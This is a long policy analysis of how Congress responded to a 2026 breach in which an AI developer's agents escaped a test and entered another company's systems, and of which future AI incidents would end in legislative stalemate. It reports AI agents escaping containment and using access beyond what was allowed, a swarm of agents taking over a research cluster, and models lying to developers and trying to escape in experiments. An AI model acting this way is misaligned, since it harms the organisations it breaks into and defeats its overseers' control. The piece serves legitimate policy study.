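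The only victims disclosed so far are the organisations whose systems the agents entered, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Writers on AI call this kind of event a warning shot, meaning that it falls short of the worst catastrophe but makes a larger danger credible. Two leading developers had such incidents within a few months, so it is harder to blame one rogue company than it was after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion.

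The public still depends on the companies to disclose these incidents, much as California depended on Cruise to describe what its car had done. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The Democrats were in the minority when they asked, so they could not compel the companies to report.

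### The two House bills of 23 July

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

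| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for larger companies | Those whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Main duties | Publish information about models and report serious incidents; larger companies also need safety plans and outside audits | Keep the ability to stop or shut down the system, and report incidents within 15 days |
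| Emergency power | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, or for 90 after a fuller finding | The Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Top civil penalty per day | $10 million per violation | $20 million |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Probably not covered |

The last row matters most for the Hugging Face breach. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the breach began during a test. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) Lieu could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test as soon as the agents reached another company. But the bill might well not have covered the breach its sponsors were responding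 to, just as the automated vehicle bills of 2017 largely did not cover the Uber crash.

The FRONTIER Act fits better because it counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident and makes large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. But to use the emergency power, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July breach caused far less harm than that, so an order would have depended on what officials thought the agents might do next.

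The breach didn't produce the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and they later split it into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but the safety rules for the largest models were in another bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill still waiting in committee in September. The breach gave supporters a new argument, though. One of them, quoted in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

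The Kill Switch Act is more closely connected to the breach. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response. Two days is little time to write a bill, so some of the text was probably ready beforehand.

### How the Senate talks stalled

The main Senate effort was a bill on catastrophic risk by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that built on one they had introduced in 2023. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, was working with them on the new bill. He had planned a summer markup, but on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, he postponed it until September because the two parties had not agreed, according to a summary by the law firm Buchanan.

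September brought more publicity than July. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). These companies were warning about their own products, whereas after Deepwater Horizon BP's rivals told Congress that the fault was BP's.

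President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and doubted that executives would sincerely ask for rules that could ruin them. He also wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Both statements appear in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Opponents of the mine safety bill made the same point about existing powers in 2010. One of them, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, by 2026 chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act. He told reporters he wasn't sure the committee would get to the bill before the election.

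The House was about to leave Washington until after the midterms. Saxena reports that 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask on 16 September for unanimous consent for a kill switch that the companies would control. He chose that idea because he thought any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

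Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

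On 29 September, the day that article appeared, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The accord is a substitute for legislation, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The talks had already broken down, so the accord didn't cause the stall, but it gave anyone who preferred not to legislate an alternative to cite. The nuclear industry's safety institute also began as a voluntary body, but a regulator that could close plants backed it.

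### Preemption again

The argument over whether federal AI rules should displace state ones began well before the breach. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

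The administration also worked against individual state bills, including one by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

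Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought that clause made it do more harm than good. The July bill would block new state duties on developers only for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The narrower clause won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

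On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with a federal "floor", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says companies should be able to follow one standard in all 50 states. He argues that conflicting requirements burden smaller businesses most. Fiefia accepts a federal role on catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objects to freezing state law while the technology changes so fast: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave fewer conflicts. All three spoke at a December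 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, ended the similar deadlock over oil spills in 1989, but by then the oil industry could no longer stop the bill. AI companies are in a stronger position because the president opposes binding rules. Many of them mainly want a single national standard from Congress, so a floor would remove their best reason to support the bill and would probably lose some Republican votes.

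### Laws that were already on the way

A list of AI rules adopted or enforced in 2025 and 2026 could easily make the breach look influential. The dates show otherwise.

| Measure | When it appeared | Connection with the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act (SB 53) | Signed September 2025 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | None |
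| Illinois's frontier AI bill (SB 315) | Passed the legislature in May 2026 | None |
| EU powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models | The 2024 AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start | None |
| Executive order on voluntary vetting of advanced models | 2 June 2026 | None |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | First version 2023 | Revised in a year of growing alarm |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft 4 June 2026; introduced 23 July | Supporters cited the breach |
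| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Presented as a response |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for controlling agents | Announced 9 September 2026 | Sponsors cited the breach |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Followed the breach and the September warnings |

Every legally binding measure in this table was in place or well advanced before OpenAI's disclosure. The European date is the most misleading because it fell 12 days after the disclosure, though legislators had set it two years earlier. The three American states had also acted before the disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with state laws, including the Illinois bill, six weeks before the disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes Illinois legislators passing their bill the month before.

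Administration officials had also begun to take security worries about AI seriously before the July breach, after dismissing them for months. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyber operations. The executive order on vetting followed in June. Although the Mythos announcement was not an accident, it may have influenced the administration more than the breach did, since the White House's only new measure after the breach was a voluntary accord.

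The breach partly explains the number of bills. But bills are easy to introduce, and Deepwater Horizon also prompted many.

### Deepfakes, chatbots and children

By the summer of 2026, according to Buchanan, Congress had passed one AI law in its current term, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes ("deepfakes"), and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without objection. Its main Senate sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, could not agree on a bill about catastrophic risk the following year.

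The victims of deepfakes include schoolgirls whose classmates made fake nude pictures of them, and some of those girls spoke publicly in favour of the law. Legislators could see harm that had already happened, and nobody disputed who had caused it. State laws on chatbots have a similar history. In October 2025, California adopted rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, after parents said the chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides.

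These cases support the idea that identifiable victims make a law easier to pass, but they differ from the frontier bills in other ways. The Take It Down Act imposes duties on people who share images and the websites that host them, but almost none on the companies that train large models. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which made a veto very unlikely. The argument that regulation would hand China the lead in AI also didn't apply to a ban on fake nude pictures of teenagers.

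Protecting children is also one of the few subjects that the sides in the preemption dispute agree on. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt state laws that protect minors. When Cruz postponed the AI markup in July, he said the committee would take up children's online safety instead. The White House's March framework also asks Congress to protect children. The rest of the framework covers electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Owen Daniels, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with it. But a law limited to the framework's subjects would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

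### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

AI played some part in the result of the congressional election. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI.

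These large majorities don't show which regulation people want. The exit poll covered AI and data centres together, and many voters dislike data centres because they expect higher electricity bills. On the same day, voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Background checks for gun buyers had even more support in polls but did much worse on the ballot.

So far the Senate has moved furthest on electricity. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from the cost of powering data centres. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had described a measure on electricity costs in September as "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Congress has also made more progress on chip exports than on frontier safety. After a security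 scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, House leaders of both parties backed adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. By the test applied to the RESTORE Act's payments to the Gulf coast, both would be laws on a side issue, because neither would make anyone test or control an AI agent more safely.

Democrats have promised more for 2027. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In late November, Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended.

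Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days of taking over, IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reported. The senators re-elected Schumer on 1 December. His spokeswoman had promised "comprehensive legislation", with work starting in January, but set no deadline. Democrats have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming chairs oppose one because it would take the subject away from them. Cruz also objects, though he told WFTV, in *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, that he hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress.

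Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If it passes, Trump can veto it. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Which AI policies Congress can change therefore depends largely on what Trump will accept. Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign.

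### A stall or an open window

The response to the AI incidents of 2026 can be read as a repeat of the response to Deepwater Horizon in 2010. After the oil spill, a dispute over liability held up safety rules that both parties supported, an election intervened, and executive action and an industry body took the place of a statute. In 2026 the dispute was over preemption, and the accord took the place of a statute. By December, nearly five months after the breach, neither chamber of Congress had voted on a frontier AI safety bill, whereas the House had already passed a drilling bill by the same stage in 2010. All the pending bills expire on 3 January.

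But the 2010 election gave the House to a party that opposed most new drilling regulation, while the 2026 election gave both chambers to the party that wants more AI regulation. The incoming majority also has draft bills and two full years to work on them. Several state laws already require much of what the FRONTIER Act would, so companies can't easily call its requirements unworkable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Her institute has taken a side in the debate, but Cruz also hopes for common ground.

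The companies' support is harder to judge. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says the large developers already accept disclosure and outside audits in principle. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI law of 2026. The association was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, although the bill offered industry some preemption. The companies' support will be easier to judge when they have to take a position on a bill that binds them and leaves state law in place.

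The evidence slightly favours the second reading, mainly because of the election. It is too early, by the standard of earlier disasters, to call the response a failure. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and 17 months after the Hugging Face breach will be December 2027.

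## Which AI incidents would be likely to end in stalemate

Many people who want AI regulation expect a visible disaster to bring it about. The Hugging Face breach had prompted several bills but no federal law by early December 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the breach and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that overcoming President Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking.

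Even a shocking AI incident may end in stalemate, which here means that two years later Congress has still passed no binding rule on how companies test, secure or control frontier AI. It might pass many other laws in that time, as it did after COVID-19.

### The hope for a warning shot

Most of the danger from advanced AI lies in the future, and legislators are reluctant to impose costs on a growing industry because of harm nobody has seen. An accident would let them respond to harm that had already happened. They might then consider proposals that look hopeless today, such as a compulsory pause in training.

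AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events that helped activists argue that a technology or a kind of research was dangerous, and nearly all contributed to some policy change. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, governments agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but European opposition to those crops rose sharply after the disease reached people, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium. However, the list includes only events that activists found useful, so it can't show how often disasters lead to reform.

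The size of a disaster is also a poor guide to whether reform will follow. In June 2026, a conference panel in Dublin discussed which shock might move governments to regulate AI. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the discussion, said that the biggest event doesn't always bring new rules, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction matter too (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*).

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, makes the main case against waiting for a disaster to prompt reform. An AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy attack that they could stop, so any disaster they survive will probably come from a weaker system, and they may draw lessons only about weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue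 that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics, or, if the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, that a smarter model would have noticed.

The claim about highly capable AI is open to doubt. Current models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might attempt something dangerous, misjudge its own abilities and fail in public. But companies could still present that failure as a reason to build better models.

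A small disaster could also have a large effect. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had largely nothing to do with them. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence, but only if some of them already wanted a ban.

### What a warning shot needs

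Writers on AI safety have suggested eight tests for whether a warning shot will work. The event must be likely, sudden, unexpected, and timely, meaning that it comes while people can still prevent something worse. It must also be visceral, so that people feel the harm and don't just read about it. People must attribute it to AI, it must provoke a backlash against further AI development, and a workable response must be available.

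Some of these tests match Birkland's definition of a focusing event and Kingdon's account of policy windows. The backlash test adds the possibility that a disaster will alarm people and still leave them wanting more of the technology, just as a country that loses a battle to enemy drones will usually buy drones.

Suppose that an event had to pass all eight tests and had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each one. It would succeed only

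0.8^8 ≈ 17%

of the time. The figures are invented, and the tests are neither independent nor all necessary. Mad cow disease helped to stop genetically modified crops without any evidence that the crops had caused it. The tests are useful for finding where a response might break down, but multiplying them makes success look rarer than it is.

Comparisons of past disasters suggest that international agreements need five things: an established body with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met these conditions well enough for governments to adopt two treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, the Soviet Union belonged to it, and radioactive fallout had drifted across Europe from a known reactor. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 caused damage in only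 one country and led to no treaty. COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. Their pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out. AI has no close equivalent of the atomic energy agency, and the two leading AI powers are rivals.

Advocates who have thought about these cases conclude that they must prepare the public before an incident. If an AI system caused deaths at several chemical plants, the first reports might blame a power failure at one and an operator at another. Many people would have settled on an explanation, or lost interest, before investigators traced the deaths to the AI system. People who already understood how an AI system could cause such harm would take that finding seriously sooner.

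Preparation may also weaken the shock, since people who have heard about a danger for years are less surprised when it arrives. The best audience is probably one that knows what an event would mean but didn't expect it so soon. Birkland's comparison of oil spills with earthquakes supports the case for preparation, since only the spills had organised advocates.

### Six features that predict stalemate

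The American cases of failed or delayed reform suggest that six features of an AI incident, or of the politics around it, would make stalemate more likely.

**AI's role cannot be proved.** The dispute over COVID-19's origin let legislators treat a bill on pathogen research as support for one side. After an AI incident, investigators might know exactly what someone did but not whether that person needed a chatbot's help. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the Dublin panel that governments had needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they could act on social media. He expects chatbots to be harder to act on because each person talks to the model alone.

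**One culprit can take the blame.** Clear evidence can cause this, as it did after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. An AI incident that investigators trace to one model is easy to present as one company's carelessness, and an outside attacker can be blamed in much the same way. Supporters of a new law therefore need evidence that other developers have the same weakness.

**AI incidents that cause diffuse or non-fatal harm would be likely to end in stalemate.** The Texas blackouts of 2011 caused no known deaths, and the state responded with a law that only required companies to file plans. People may also blame the wrong institution for diffuse harm. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University suggested in Dublin that AI failures in finance might make the public lose trust in banks and governments but not in AI itself. She thinks society has very little tolerance for harm to children, so that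 is a likely exception.

**The proposed remedy is more AI.** After school shootings, many Republicans proposed armed staff. After cyberattacks on water systems, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced a bipartisan bill to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier AI models. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) puts the cost of the trial programme at $100 million. Utilities may well need this help, but the bill treats AI developers as suppliers of the solution and does not address how they build their models.

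**Opponents invoke China.** At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September, members disagreed over whether slowing development would give China the lead (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). None of the earlier cases has a close equivalent, though the nearest is the fear of lost jobs in Louisiana after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The argument about China could remain persuasive after a serious disaster, because a more dangerous technology may also look more valuable to a rival.

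The parties already disagree on the bill. In early December, House Democrats called for new guardrails in response to the hacks, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing law (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

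Six cases are too few to show how much weight each feature deserves. The last two features depend more on the politics of 2026 than on any particular incident, so an election or a change of mind at the White House could remove them.

### Three hypothetical incidents

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each feature would apply to three invented incidents in the next few years.

| Feature | Contained breach by one laboratory's agents | Pandemic with suspected AI assistance | AI-aided attack on a city's water or power |
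|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role cannot be proved | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| One culprit can take the blame | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Harm is diffuse or non-fatal | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| The remedy on offer is more AI | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Opponents invoke China | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| The parties already disagree on the bill | Strong | Partial | Partial |

#### A contained breach

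In this scenario, one company's agents escape from a test, enter another organisation's computers and do little damage before someone stops them. Nobody could reasonably deny AI's role. The remedy would also be fairly obvious, since the company would be at fault for losing control of its agents even if better defences elsewhere could have stopped them. The company could still blame a badly configured test, but this would be less convincing than it once was because OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such incidents.

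Another contained breach would probably end in stalemate, mainly because nobody would be hurt. It would also revive the dispute over preemption that stalled the frontier bills in 2026. The most plausible exception is a narrow law on incident reporting.

Courts might act first. Liu reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California in September over the Hugging Face breach, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, wants developers to pay for damage their systems cause. A judgment against OpenAI would give other companies a reason to be careful, but opponents of a statute could cite it as proof that existing law works.

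#### A pandemic with suspected AI assistance

Here a new disease kills hundreds of thousands of people, and some investigators suspect that its maker had help from an AI system. To connect the deaths with AI, they would have to show that someone made the pathogen, identify that person, and establish that the AI's help mattered. If they were 70 per cent sure of each step, given the one before, they would be only

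0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

sure of the whole account. A developer's records might settle the matter, but only if the person had used a service that kept them.

Congress would be busy with relief, as it was in 2020, and AI would probably be helping to design vaccines. Legislators would have a strong reason to fund more of that work, which would make it harder to justify restricting the companies doing it. They might agree more easily on tighter laboratory controls.

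Three features that favor stalemate would apply less strongly to a suspected AI-aided pandemic than to a breach. The harm would be spread across the country, but many people would have died. Stopping models from helping with biological weapons would barely slow the US in its race with China, and members of both parties have supported government checks for whether models can give such help. Legislators could also justify a rule by the probability that AI was involved, without waiting for proof. But they had the same option after COVID-19 and didn't take it. A suspected AI-aided pandemic could therefore do the most harm of the three incidents and still have the least effect on AI law.

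#### An attack on water or power

Finally, suppose attackers using AI cut off a city's water or electricity for several days, and some people die. The event would be sudden, local and easy to film. In 2021, after criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline's computers, its owner shut the pipeline down, causing petrol queues across the south-eastern United States. Federal officials soon issued compulsory security rules for pipelines.

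A similar response is likely here, so this incident is the most likely to produce a binding rule quickly. But the rule would probably apply to utilities. Most people would blame the attackers first, particularly if they worked for a foreign government, and then ask why the utility had been so easy to attack. Investigators might find AI tools on the attackers' computers without being able to show that the attack had depended on them. Better protection for water systems would be real safety reform, but it would place no new requirements on frontier AI developers.

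The outlook would change if a developer's own escaped agents caused the same outage. AI's role would be clear, no outside attacker would share the blame, and people would have died. If a second company had recently had a similar escape, only the arguments about China and preemption would remain at full strength. Wiblin's list of events that might shift Congress likewise includes a breach that interrupts services ordinary people use.

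### Reasons AI may be different

#### Leaders may fear for their own lives

An explosion in a West Virginia mine never threatened the members of Congress who voted on mine safety. Many researchers believe a single AI accident could kill everyone, including presidents and senators. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette", WPXI reports. Leaders who believed this might treat AI like the threat of war and act without waiting for a disaster.

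An AI incident that threatens leaders themselves could still end in stalemate. They would first have to believe the danger was real, and Trump has called such warnings a hoax. Fear can also lead to competition. The United States and the Soviet Union both understood early on what nuclear weapons could do to them, but they couldn't agree on the terms of disarmament and built thousands more. They didn't sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. COVID-19 put Trump himself in hospital in October 2020, and Congress still passed no general law on risky pathogen research.

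Leaders would provide evidence for this reply if they accepted a real sacrifice, such as slower progress at American companies, before any AI accident had killed people. If they heard the same secret briefings and kept voting along party lines, that would be evidence against it.

#### Companies are asking for rules

Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said in November that no industry had ever before asked Congress to regulate it. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* reports his explanation that each company fears its competitors would win if it alone held back. That fear gives a company good reason to want rules that bind everyone.

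The request is less unusual than Fitzpatrick thinks. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s, when it had substitutes to sell. The car industry wanted federal legislation in 2017, largely because it would override state rules. A company can sincerely want a law while opposing the parts that would cost it most.

Lobbying records would be better evidence of the developers' positions than speeches. If the largest developers pressed reluctant Republicans to vote for compulsory audits, the comparison with coal and oil companies would be much weaker. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the September hearing. One refusal proves little, but a habit of supporting rules in general while avoiding questions about specific ones would support the comparison.

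#### Incidents may recur quickly

A failed response to one incident matters less if another soon follows. Suppose each incident has a 10 per cent chance of producing a law, and five happen within two years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Repeated AI incidents probably wouldn't be independent chances to pass a reform, because the same president and the same 41 senators could block the bill each time. Repetition would help only if it changed some of their minds or gave voters a reason to replace them. Repeated tanker spills helped to pass the Oil Pollution Act, but repeated mass shootings have done much less to change federal gun laws.

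People may also get used to AI incidents. If Anyone Builds It points out that models have lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, with little public reaction. It predicts that slightly worse behaviour won't be news. Phil Aroneanu, whose group campaigns for a halt to frontier development, expects the opposite. He told the Associated Press that even politicians who now oppose limits know their position can't last, and that once it breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

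Researchers could test these predictions by counting news stories, hearings and new Republican supporters of the main bills after each incident. If the counts rose from one incident to the next while severity stayed similar, that would favour Aroneanu's prediction. A decline even as incidents got worse would suggest that people had stopped paying attention.

### Preparations that could change the odds

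#### Drafted bills

Congress had more options for AI in late 2026 than it had for deepwater drilling in 2010. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports, let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and allow states to set stricter rules. The act's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published only an outline by November and were still asking for advice on the text.

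Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency could then check whether the models might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this with Trump's June executive order, which makes participation voluntary. The bill would be a better response to a pandemic or an attack on a power grid than to the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

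That mismatch is a reason to prepare several bills for different accidents. Wiblin wants people to draft legislation now because he expects that in the days after a severe incident, the public will be angry and legislators will know much less about AI than those working on it today. He may be right, but advance drafting doesn't guarantee a good law, since the Patriot Act also relied on ideas that people had prepared earlier.

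#### An independent investigator

In November, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major incidents and recommend changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board could not issue or enforce rules, and that its reviews would not assign legal liability. These limits might make companies more willing to cooperate. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

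The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it would be less independent than the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash. A majority of members would have to approve each investigation, which could be difficult in a politically sensitive case. But a statute would make the board harder to abolish. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board was created under an executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

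Investigators would also face a technical limit, because AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a specific cause and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, NASA traced the probable cause of the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967 to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Investigators of an AI incident could still find out who set up a test, what the agents could reach and why nobody stopped them sooner. Much of the value of the Uber crash investigation came from questions like these.

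Investigators would have to work fast, since the Uber investigation took 20 months and both vehicle bills had expired by then. A short public report within two or three months would be more useful to Congress than a complete one in the next term. Lau and colleagues report that a new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess incidents quickly and advise colleagues on a response. It has more than two dozen members from both parties, so it could help spread an agreed account before competing ones became established, though it has no investigative powers.

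#### Incident reports and preserved records

Compulsory reports would make it harder to blame one company, because they would show whether others had similar failures. They would also reveal near misses that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. Wiblin says the public still lacks the full story of an episode in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, but reports will help only if they cover internal tests and unreleased models.

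Incident reports summarise what a company thinks happened. To check them, investigators need the original records of what a model received, what it did and who changed its permissions. A law could require developers to keep these records for a fixed period and to suspend deletion once they learn of a serious incident. This would matter most after a suspected AI-aided pandemic, because the link to AI might take months to emerge.

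Keeping everyone's conversations for years would seriously intrude on privacy. Congress could limit the duty to keep records to powerful agents and conversations that safety systems had flagged, and require a court order to open them. But a safety system that failed to stop someone might also have failed to flag the conversation. People who run a model on their own computers would leave no records with a developer.

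#### Duties that start automatically

Congress could decide before an incident what will follow it. Suppose a law required any developer whose agents entered another organisation's computers without permission to suspend similar tests until an outside auditor had approved new safeguards. This restriction would take effect without a vote after the incident, when 41 senators can currently block a new one. It would also stay in place if 41 senators opposed its repeal.

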